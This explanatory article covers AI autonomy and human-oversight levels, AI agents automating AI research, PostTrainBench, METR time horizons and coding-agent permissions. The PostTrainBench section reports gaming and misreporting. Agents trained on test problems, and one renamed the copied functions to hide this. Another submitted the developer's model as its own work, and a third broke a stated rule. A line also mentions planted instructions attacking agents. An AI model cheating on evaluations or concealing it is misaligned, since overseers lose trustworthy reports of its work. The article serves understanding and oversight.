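# AI systems that work without human intervention, and the oversight they need

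## What it means for an AI system to work without human intervention

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in data and produces an output, such as a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of text. Sometimes a person decides what to do with the output, and sometimes the system acts on it directly. For example, a bank's software may refuse a loan before any employee has opened the application, or a programming assistant may spend hours editing files and running tests after one short request. Such systems work, to varying degrees, without human intervention. Engineers and regulators disagree about how much autonomy is safe and what people have to do to stay in charge.

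Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of methods for making AI models understandable, that AI systems had grown so sophisticated that "almost no human intervention is required for their design and deployment". They give no citation or evidence for this claim, which appears in the opening paragraph of their introduction and mostly serves to introduce the survey's real subject, people's need to understand decisions that affect their lives. The claim also covers both design and deployment, and it could easily be true of one but not the other.

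### Design and deployment

Design means everything that happens before a system goes into use, when people or software choose the data and the model's architecture, write code, and train and test the model. Deployment means putting the system to use and running it, so that its outputs affect people or other systems. The amount of human involvement can differ between the two stages. For example, a team might build a system by hand and then leave it to run alone, or software might do most of the building and a person then approve every output.

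The claim about design looks wrong for 2019. The survey itself urges developers to treat interpretability as "an additional design driver", which would make little sense if people did almost no design work. In the *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, experts still select, train, tune and verify models, and labelling the training data generally takes human knowledge. Deployment also needs people to run pilots, check that the new system works with the old ones and handle legal compliance.

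In 2019, AI systems worked without people in a narrower sense. Once people had set up a system, it could produce outputs all day without them, and the core of training, in which a model's internal settings take their final values, ran by itself. AI systems have since taken over far more of the design work, so the sentence describes 2026 better than it described 2019.

That automatic core of training is also why people find these models so hard to inspect. Consider a model that scores loan applications. It reads 20 facts about an applicant (income, debts, missed payments and so on) and returns an estimate of the risk of default. If a programmer had written it as a set of rules, anyone could find the line that refuses applicants with more than three missed payments. A neural network contains no such line. It consists of small units in layers, and each unit does one sum:

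output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the numbers from the previous layer. The w's and the b are the unit's parameters, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative results into zero. With 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and a single output unit, the loan model has 12,301 parameters. Training sets their values without anyone choosing them. It runs the network on past loans with known outcomes and repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *What is AI?*, the OECD's explainer on its definition of an AI system, describes this as working out relationships between parameters "without precise instructions".

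An inspector could print all 12,301 numbers and still not know why an application failed. The count of missed payments enters 100 different sums in the first layer, and the second layer mixes the results with everything else about the applicant, so no single parameter represents the rule that missed payments count against an applicant. This network is also tiny compared with most deep networks. According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, researchers call deep networks black boxes because they have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters.

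### Autonomy, capability and agency

The deployment half of the 2019 claim has become harder to judge since language models acquired tools. An agent, in the plain sense, is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, but there is no standard definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote the AI company OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from its rival Anthropic, which stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Both companies include independence in their definitions, which makes it awkward to ask how independent a particular agent is, while a definition based on tools leaves that question open.

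A coding agent is a typical case. It is a language model with permission to read and change a software project's files, run commands and tests, and perhaps publish the result. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it may take dozens of steps, each building on the last, whereas the loan model gives a single answer about one applicant.

Autonomy, capability and agency are separate properties of an AI system. Autonomy is the degree to which the system works without human involvement. The OECD's explainer adds that humans first delegate the work to the system. Capability is how well the system performs, and agency is the range of actions it can take.

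Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. They argue that autonomy is also separate from agency, and give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs continuously in the background, working through large volumes of sums without supervision. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe the reverse, a "Supertool" that can update official database records or send out formal notices, but only when a human operator triggers each step.

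Safin and Balta note that more autonomy leaves people fewer chances to catch errors, so a sensible deployment restricts the agent's access as supervision decreases. An agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal page can reasonably run unsupervised because it cannot alter any official record. Safin and Balta also treat reversibility as a matter of agency. Requiring a manager to sign off on a payment, for example, does not make the payment easier to undo.

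Autonomy and capability are a bit harder to separate than Feng and colleagues suggest, as their own proposal for measuring autonomy shows. They would first let an agent attempt a set of tasks alone, and rate it fully autonomous if it passes. If it fails, a helper provides approvals, then advice, then more help until it passes. An agent that was built to run unattended but does its job badly would be rated less autonomous than it is in use, even though this is the kind of agent an overseer would want to know about. Official definitions have a more basic problem. Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found that legal definitions consistently confuse what a model can do with how engineers have built the agent around it.

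### In, on and out of the loop

A person's role while a system runs is usually described in terms of a loop. The OECD framework distinguishes four arrangements, using a typology from 1980s aviation research. With "human support", the system only recommends, and a person uses or ignores the recommendation. With a human in the loop, the system acts if a person agrees. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person vetoes. With humans out of the loop, it acts without anyone involved. For the loan model, that could mean an officer who weighs the score along with other things, an officer who must confirm each refusal before it goes out, an officer who has until midnight to stop the day's refusals, or no officer.

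In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that a person "in the loop" has a different kind of role from a person "on the loop". A person is in the loop if the process would produce no output without them, and on the loop if it would continue by default but they could have stopped or changed the result. Older scales treat the difference as a small one. In one influential ranking of automation levels, the computer acts at level five only if a human approves, and at level six unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. The distinction matters most when the person is asleep, overloaded or elsewhere, because a system that needs approval will then do nothing, while one that only allows a veto will go ahead.

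The test concerns only causation, so a compulsory signature counts as a gate even if the signer never reads the form. Baum and Laux state that a person in the right position does not provide effective oversight without the information, ability and authority to use that position.

A single label usually doesn't cover a whole system. For example, a car might ask its driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop), pick a route that the driver may override (on the loop), and brake in an emergency faster than any driver could react. Under the OECD's wording, the braking is out of the loop. Baum and Laux would still say that a person has "anticipatory" control from on the loop if they set the trigger distances beforehand and can revise them based on how the car behaves. That seems a fair description of who controls the braking over time, but a stretch for an individual emergency.

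"Human in the loop" is also ambiguous because the phrase comes from several fields. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the human is an operator who prevents harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the use of force; and to machine learning, where human feedback helps train the model. A company can therefore truthfully report having humans in the loop even if their only role is to label data.

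### Five levels, by what the user does

For agents, a finer scale is useful, since one task may contain hundreds of actions. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role that remains for the user. To show that the levels are a design choice, they keep the agent, its tools and the request the same (a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the user's part. The same exercise with a coding agent looks like this:

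| Level | User's role | How the coding agent works | What the programmer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Completes a line or answers a question on request | Plans and directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the coding | Edits the plan, takes over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work, asks for preferences and expert advice | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes |
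| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Approves or refuses, supplies what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything, finds its own way around obstacles | Reads the logs, presses an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse. In the original example, a level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the final report, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format itself and asks the user to approve it. The distinction matters because it determines what a person can still prevent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of documented agent failures, sorted its cases into two levels of autonomy. The "high" level included both users who approved a plan beforehand and users who saw only a summary afterwards, although only those who saw the plan had a chance to stop it.

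The "user" in the scale may itself be an AI agent, so an agent that constantly checks in with another agent can rank low on autonomy even when no human is involved. The level is therefore of little use for judging human oversight unless one knows who the user is. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts organisations' in-house agents by risk, adopts the scale and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

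*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation into a scale from A.0 (no autonomy) to A.5 (full autonomy), based on how many tasks a system can do by itself and under what conditions. It places ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model Claude 3.5 with tools at A.3, and a Waymo driverless car at A.4. A separate scale, "efficacy", covers how much a system can affect its surroundings. AlphaGo falls well below Claude on that scale because it is confined to a board game. An agent that could finish a job alone but has orders to ask at every step would rate low on Feng and colleagues' user-based levels, but could rate high on a scale based on what the system can do.

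Even words that the scales share can mislead. Level 2 of a scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent compare with the others, is "AI as a consultant", where the AI advises the human, but at level 3 of the user-based scale the human is the consultant and advises the AI.

The coding agent's level depends on how it is used. As an autocomplete tool, it is at level 1. More commonly, it works by itself and asks permission for risky commands, which puts it at level 4. If the programmer waives those permissions, it moves towards level 5 but does not reach it as long as the programmer can interrupt with new instructions. How much autonomy users actually give it has to be measured.

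The levels fit the loan model less well because they were made for agents. If an officer treats the score as one fact among several, the officer is an operator and the model is at level 1. If the bank's system settles clear cases and holds doubtful ones for an officer to decide, level 4 is about right. If it settles every case, level 5 is about right. The OECD's slides for the launch of its framework, *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), rate credit scoring as medium autonomy with a human on the loop, meaning that an employee can veto. Strictly, no level matches that arrangement, because a level 4 user approves decisions and a level 5 user can only switch the whole system off. Safin and Balta fix this without comment in their version, where the level 5 observer "can intervene".

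Level 1 can also overstate the human's role. An officer who formally decides but almost always follows the score adds little, and Baum and Laux note that the EU's highest court, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. All five levels describe the user, who in this case works for the bank, and leave out the applicant, who cannot opt out, according to the OECD slides.

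## How AI systems do the work of designing and training AI

In 2019 the best evidence that AI could be designed with little human involvement was neural architecture search, a family of methods in which software chooses the architecture of a neural network. The architecture covers the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and how the layers connect. Engineers usually chose these through experience and trial and error.

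Architecture search treats the choice as two optimisation problems, one nested inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds good parameter values, or weights, for one given architecture. The outer problem is to find the architecture that makes the fewest errors after training, measured on validation data, which are examples kept out of the training set:

a* = argmin over a in A of E_val(a, w*(a))

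where w*(a) = argmin over w of L_train(a, w)

"Argmin" means the choice that gives the lowest value. A is the search space, the set of architectures the software may consider, and a is one of them. w is the weights, L_train is the error on the training data, and E_val is the error on the validation data.

For the loan model, one candidate might be the original network with two layers of 100 units, and another a network with three layers of 50 units, which has about half as many parameters. The software trains both on the same past loans, compares their predictions on loans left out of the training data, and keeps the better one. This method takes a lot of computation because each candidate needs its own training run.

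Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published one of the first large results in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A small "controller" network designed an architecture layer by layer, picking each layer's settings from short lists. The system trained the proposed network to recognise objects in small photographs, then used its validation accuracy as a reward, so that the controller became more likely to propose designs like the accurate ones. It trained 12,800 networks this way, using 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. A later Google paper said the search took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. The network it produced had an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then widened every layer themselves, which lowered the error rate to 3.65%, about level with the best hand-designed networks of the time.

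By 2019 newer methods had cut the computing time for a search to a few GPU-days, mainly by letting candidate architectures share weights. That year Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking architectures at random from the same search space worked about as well as some of the leading search methods. This suggests that much of the credit belonged to the people who designed the search space.

Architecture search automated one design decision, within limits that people had set. People also chose the data, the measure of error and the computing budget, and decided whether to release the result. At the bank, somebody would still have to decide what counts as a default and whether the model may use an applicant's postcode.

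### How an agent trains a language model

Coding agents can now do much more of the job, including finding data, choosing a training method and writing the code. The clearest public test of this covers post-training, the stage that teaches a base language model to follow instructions and do particular tasks well. Before post-training, the model has only learned to continue text, so it may answer a question with more questions.

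*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one GPU and up to 10 hours to train a small base model to do well on a test. Each run uses one of four base models and one of seven tests, in areas such as mathematics, programming and health advice. The agent has internet access but gets no training data, starter code or suggested strategy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, notes that the rules allow no human interaction. An agent may not train on the test questions, change the scoring code or submit a different model. A separate language model checks each run for cheating, and a flagged run receives the score the base model had before the agent trained it.

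Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to complete short Python functions:

1. The agent wrote a to-do list, checked the clock and the GPU, and tested the base model on 20 problems. It solved none.
2. It searched the web for a set of programming exercises and wrote a training script for supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on questions paired with good answers. The script included a filter to remove exercises that matched the test.
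3. It started training on about 203,000 examples. After almost six hours the job was 38% done, with nine hours still to go, and it hit a time limit.
4. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained successfully.
5. The new model would not load because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out why, downloaded the file and measured a score of 28.7%.
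6. It used the remaining time to train on 30,000 examples, reached 37.3% and saved that model as its answer.

The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model, plus at most about $30 for the GPU. No person chose the data or fixed the errors. But the agent spent more than half its time on a job that could never have finished. An experienced engineer would probably have spotted the problem from the progress bar within minutes.

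The overall score is a weighted average over the seven tests. Each test's weight is proportional to 1 / (makers' score − base score), so tests on which the makers' own post-training achieved smaller gains count for more. In the early-2026 paper, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions tuned by the models' makers. In the later conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scored 27.9%.

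Those scores are already out of date. In the most recent comparison, from *TrainExplorer*, a paper from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2%. The paper's own system, a team of specialised agents built on the model GLM-5.2, scored 39.0%. The comparison does not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, so the best current agents may well do better.

| Test | Approximate weight | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, November 2026 | Makers' own versions |
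|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 23% | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 22% | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 18% | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| Programming | 11% | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| School mathematics | 9% | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Creative writing | 9% | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| Calling software tools | 7% | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
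| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

The early gains were less impressive than they look. About 60% of Opus 4.6's improvement over the base models came from two tests, tool calling and science. The science test is multiple choice, and a score of 25.5% is roughly what guessing would give, so the trained models had mostly learned to answer in the right format. The base models scored 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples. For this reason, Rank and colleagues expected reaching about 30% to be relatively easy, and thought that getting near 50% would take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or learning from a stronger model's outputs.

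The November scores are past the range where improvement is easy. Competition mathematics, creative writing and health advice account for about four-fifths of the remaining gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the makers' versions. Agents now beat the makers on tool calling, but the comparison favours the agents because each one optimises for a single test, while the makers wanted a model that was good at many things. Small differences between systems don't mean much, because GPT-5.4 with the same Codex software scores anywhere from 19.0% to 23.2% depending on the paper.

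Some agents cheated. In the paper's extended round of tests, the checking model raised 23 flags for training on test material, spread over five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it had copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed repeatedly to train its model, then submitted the finished version made by the model's developer and admitted this in a comment in the script. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid interface, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was by then no longer in the text the model could process.

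The cases show that a high score from an unsupervised agent needs checking before anyone relies on it. The evidence is thin for the further suggestion that more capable agents break the rules more. The top scorer had the most flags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had none.

### How much of the work AI does inside AI companies

A ten-hour exercise with a small model is very different from building a frontier model, which takes large teams and enormous amounts of computing power. The main evidence about AI's role in frontier development comes from the companies building these models, which have a stake in the findings.

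Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Google and OpenAI that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The share of code AI writes is weak evidence of who decided what the code should do, and the amount of code is a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

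Anthropic also gives each new model the same research exercise, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't show how much faster real training would become. The results are more informative as a comparison between models, and with a person doing the same task.

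A more open-ended experiment asked whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The experiment scored each method by how much of a gap it closed:

gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. A group of Claude agents, which proposed the hypotheses, ran the tests and shared their findings with each other, closed 97%. If the weak supervisor's accuracy were 60% and the strong model's were 80%, closing 23% of the gap would mean 64.6% accuracy and closing 97% would mean 79.4%.

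The two sides did not have equal resources. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, whereas two people working normal hours would put in perhaps 80 to 100 hours in a week. People had also picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. An agent that can try hundreds of ideas against a fixed score has a big advantage on this kind of problem, but much of AI research has no such score.

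By August 2026 Anthropic was reporting on AI's role in its research and development as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues take the figures from the company's *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (2026), which uses a scale devised by Epoch AI. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, and more than 90% is at the level "AI collaborates" or higher, so in most of the work AI takes part without leading. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. On the five-level scale for agents, the person's role then falls somewhere between consultant and approver.

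OpenAI uses different measures, so the two companies are hard to compare directly. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As of mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. These figures measure running time rather than work done, so an agent that spends six hours on a training job that fails still adds six hours to the total.

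OpenAI's figures on interventions are a better measure of autonomy. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Researchers therefore often contributed to the agents' success on longer tasks.

### How much faster AI development has become

If AI writes most of the code, one might expect AI development to be several times faster. The gain is smaller because some parts of the work have not sped up, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

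overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the project would go only 5 times faster. Anthropic says it has already run into this, with human code review becoming a new bottleneck. Computing power is another constraint, since having ten times as many ideas for experiments doesn't give a researcher more GPUs to run them on.

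In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It has also argued that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes that conversion. Its guess is that progress would double if researchers' own work went about five times faster. On that view, a true fourfold gain would be very significant, which is also a reason to doubt that the gain was that large.

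In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

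The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, and METR compared it with an earlier period. An outside team with access to internal data is a better source than a staff poll. A doubling, with a wide margin of error, is probably the best current figure for one leading company.

### Who chooses the problems and judges the results

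METR also found that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. This supports a common objection to talk of AI building AI, which is that humans still do the most important work by choosing which problems to pursue and deciding which results to believe. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

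Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives two replies to the objection. The first is that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI is now good at that kind of work. The second is that research judgement may just be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

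Anthropic has tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed the models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see the rest of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was better. It preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 in 51% of the comparisons, and that of Mythos Preview in 64% in April 2026.

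This is a weak comparison with human judgement, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it included only cases where the human's choice left room for improvement. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, the model would make the better choice more often than the researcher only if more than about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were wrong turns. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because it compares models on the same cases, and it shows that models are getting better at suggesting a way out of a dead end. Nobody has tested models in the same way on picking a research programme, which is a much larger decision.

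Independent evidence from PostTrainBench mostly supports the objection. Agents could use any training method, but all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. They often rewrote their scripts several times to adjust the data and settings, but seldom reconsidered the method. *TrainExplorer* calls this "strategy lock-in" and found that Claude Code switched strategy only 9.5% of the time.

People can reduce this weakness by giving agents human expertise in a form they can reuse. *TrainExplorer* gave its agents a library of more than 300 research papers and made them change one component at a time, so that they could tell what had helped. The switch rate rose to 37.5%, and the overall score was 7.3 points higher than Claude Code's with the same underlying model. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) turned the working habits of human engineers into procedures for an agent,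 such as checking the data format before training and logging each experiment. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2% to 26.9%. In both cases people had to supply the judgement only once, and agents can reuse it in every later run. This is one way the human share of the work shrinks even if models never develop much research taste of their own.

It is harder to tell from the companies' data whether AI is taking over the choice of problems. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction, although output had grown in every category since January. But OpenAI measured the volume of text, and planning would be a small fraction of that even if agents did all of it, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the code for it may run to thousands of lines.

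Judging results looks like the least secure part of the human role. Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" requires a person to approve the output but, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, does not require that person to understand it. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and they therefore propose audits of what staff understand. A person who approves work without reading it still counts as supervising in the statistics, so the figures for human involvement are best read as upper limits on how much people decide.

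The objection is right that AI does not yet run research by itself, but AI could still make research much faster. By Amdahl's law, if people kept 5% of the work and AI did the rest almost instantly, development could go up to 20 times faster, at least until computing power ran short.

### How much of the 2019 claim holds now

In 2019, "almost no human intervention" was a poor description of how AI models were designed, even with architecture search. Today it accurately describes some complete tasks. An agent in PostTrainBench turns a raw model into a trained one without human help. A bank could probably get a usable loan model from a coding agent in an afternoon, if someone had already decided what the model should predict and from which data.

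The claim that AI is designed and trained with almost no human intervention is still false for frontier models, though much less so. AI writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments, but it leads only about a quarter of the research at the one company that has published such a figure, and people there are still supposed to approve what it produces. Much of the programming does involve almost no human intervention, but people are still substantially involved in choosing goals and deciding whether to release a model.

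## How AI agents act once deployed and how much freedom they get

How much a deployed coding agent does on its own depends on the task, the agent's permissions and the habits of the person using it.

### The agent's cycle

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model that carries out its requests and sends back the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, treats an agent as a combination of model, harness, environment and the person or institution that delegates the work. Most of the practical controls, including approval gates, spending limits and the handling of passwords, are in the harness. The model can only request an action, which the harness then carries out, blocks or refers to a person.

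Suppose the bank's online loan form rejects any postcode typed with a space, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The programmer writes the request, and the harness adds standing instructions and a list of tools. Someone has already set the permissions, such as which folders the agent may change, which commands it may run, whether it can reach the internet and which actions need approval.
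2. The agent plans. It might decide to find the code that checks postcodes, write a test that reproduces the bug and then change the code. The programmer can ask to see the plan first, and this is the cheapest moment to correct a misunderstanding.
3. The model requests a tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness checks the request against the permissions and, if they say so, waits for the programmer to approve it.
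4. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads. The model then picks its next step. Steps 3 and 4 may repeat dozens of times, and the programmer can interrupt at any point.
5. The agent may hand part of the job to other agents, for example to look for the same bug in other forms. Each of them runs its own cycle and may return only a summary, so the programmer may never see the individual steps. Someone has to decide beforehand what these helpers may do.
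6. The agent stops when it judges the job finished, needs an answer or reaches a limit on time or cost. The programmer can review the changes before customers see them, unless the agent also has permission to publish.

An agent depends heavily on reading the results of its actions, because small errors add up. If each of 40 steps had an independent 98% chance of being right, all 40 would be right only about 45% of the time. An agent that sees a failed test can fix the mistake. But reading also exposes the agent to attack, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file it reads.

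Zhu and Cai argue that the final check should test the actual state of the system rather than rely only on the model's report of whether it succeeded. For the postcode bug, that means running the tests and trying the form.

### How long a task an agent can complete

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is the time horizon from the evaluation group METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

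To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

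Here t is the time a human needs to complete the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If h were 12 hours and β were 1, the agent would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours and always failed at another third, so running the agent again would often not have helped.

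The last well-documented time horizon is already some months old. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the models could already do nearly all of the test's tasks, that few of those tasks are very long, and that many of the human times for the very long ones are guesses. METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

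In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A time horizon of twelve hours is almost certainly too low for the best current agents on well-specified software tasks, but it may be far too high for work that depends on judgement.

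The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Difficulty rises steadily only outside that range. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

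The time horizon measures how difficult a task is. METR says it is not the time an agent can run unattended, though people often read it that way. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person 12 hours might take an agent three. An agent could also run for days answering a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, but METR would count this as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

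The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can safely be left alone. Zhu and Cai point out that many uses need far better than 50% reliability, and that METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios are rough, because they rest on extrapolations and the companies' tasks are different, but METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

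### How much freedom users give in practice

The best public data on what agents are allowed to do, as distinct from what they can do, come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but could see only single tool calls in Anthropic's public interface for developers, which covers thousands of other companies' agents. Claude labelled the data, partly because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

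The Claude Code results measure "turns". A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.

| Measure | From | To | What the comparison is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds | Little change over several months |
| 99.9th-percentile turn | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | October 2025 and January 2026 |
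| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with under 50 sessions and users with 750 |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | Users with about 10 sessions and more experienced users |
| Human interventions per session | 5.4 | 3.3 | Anthropic's own staff, August and December |

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which nearly doubled, reflects rare, ambitious uses, since only one turn in a thousand is longer. It grew smoothly and did not jump when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust and product improvements mattered as well as capability. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may explain the decline, and people may also have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

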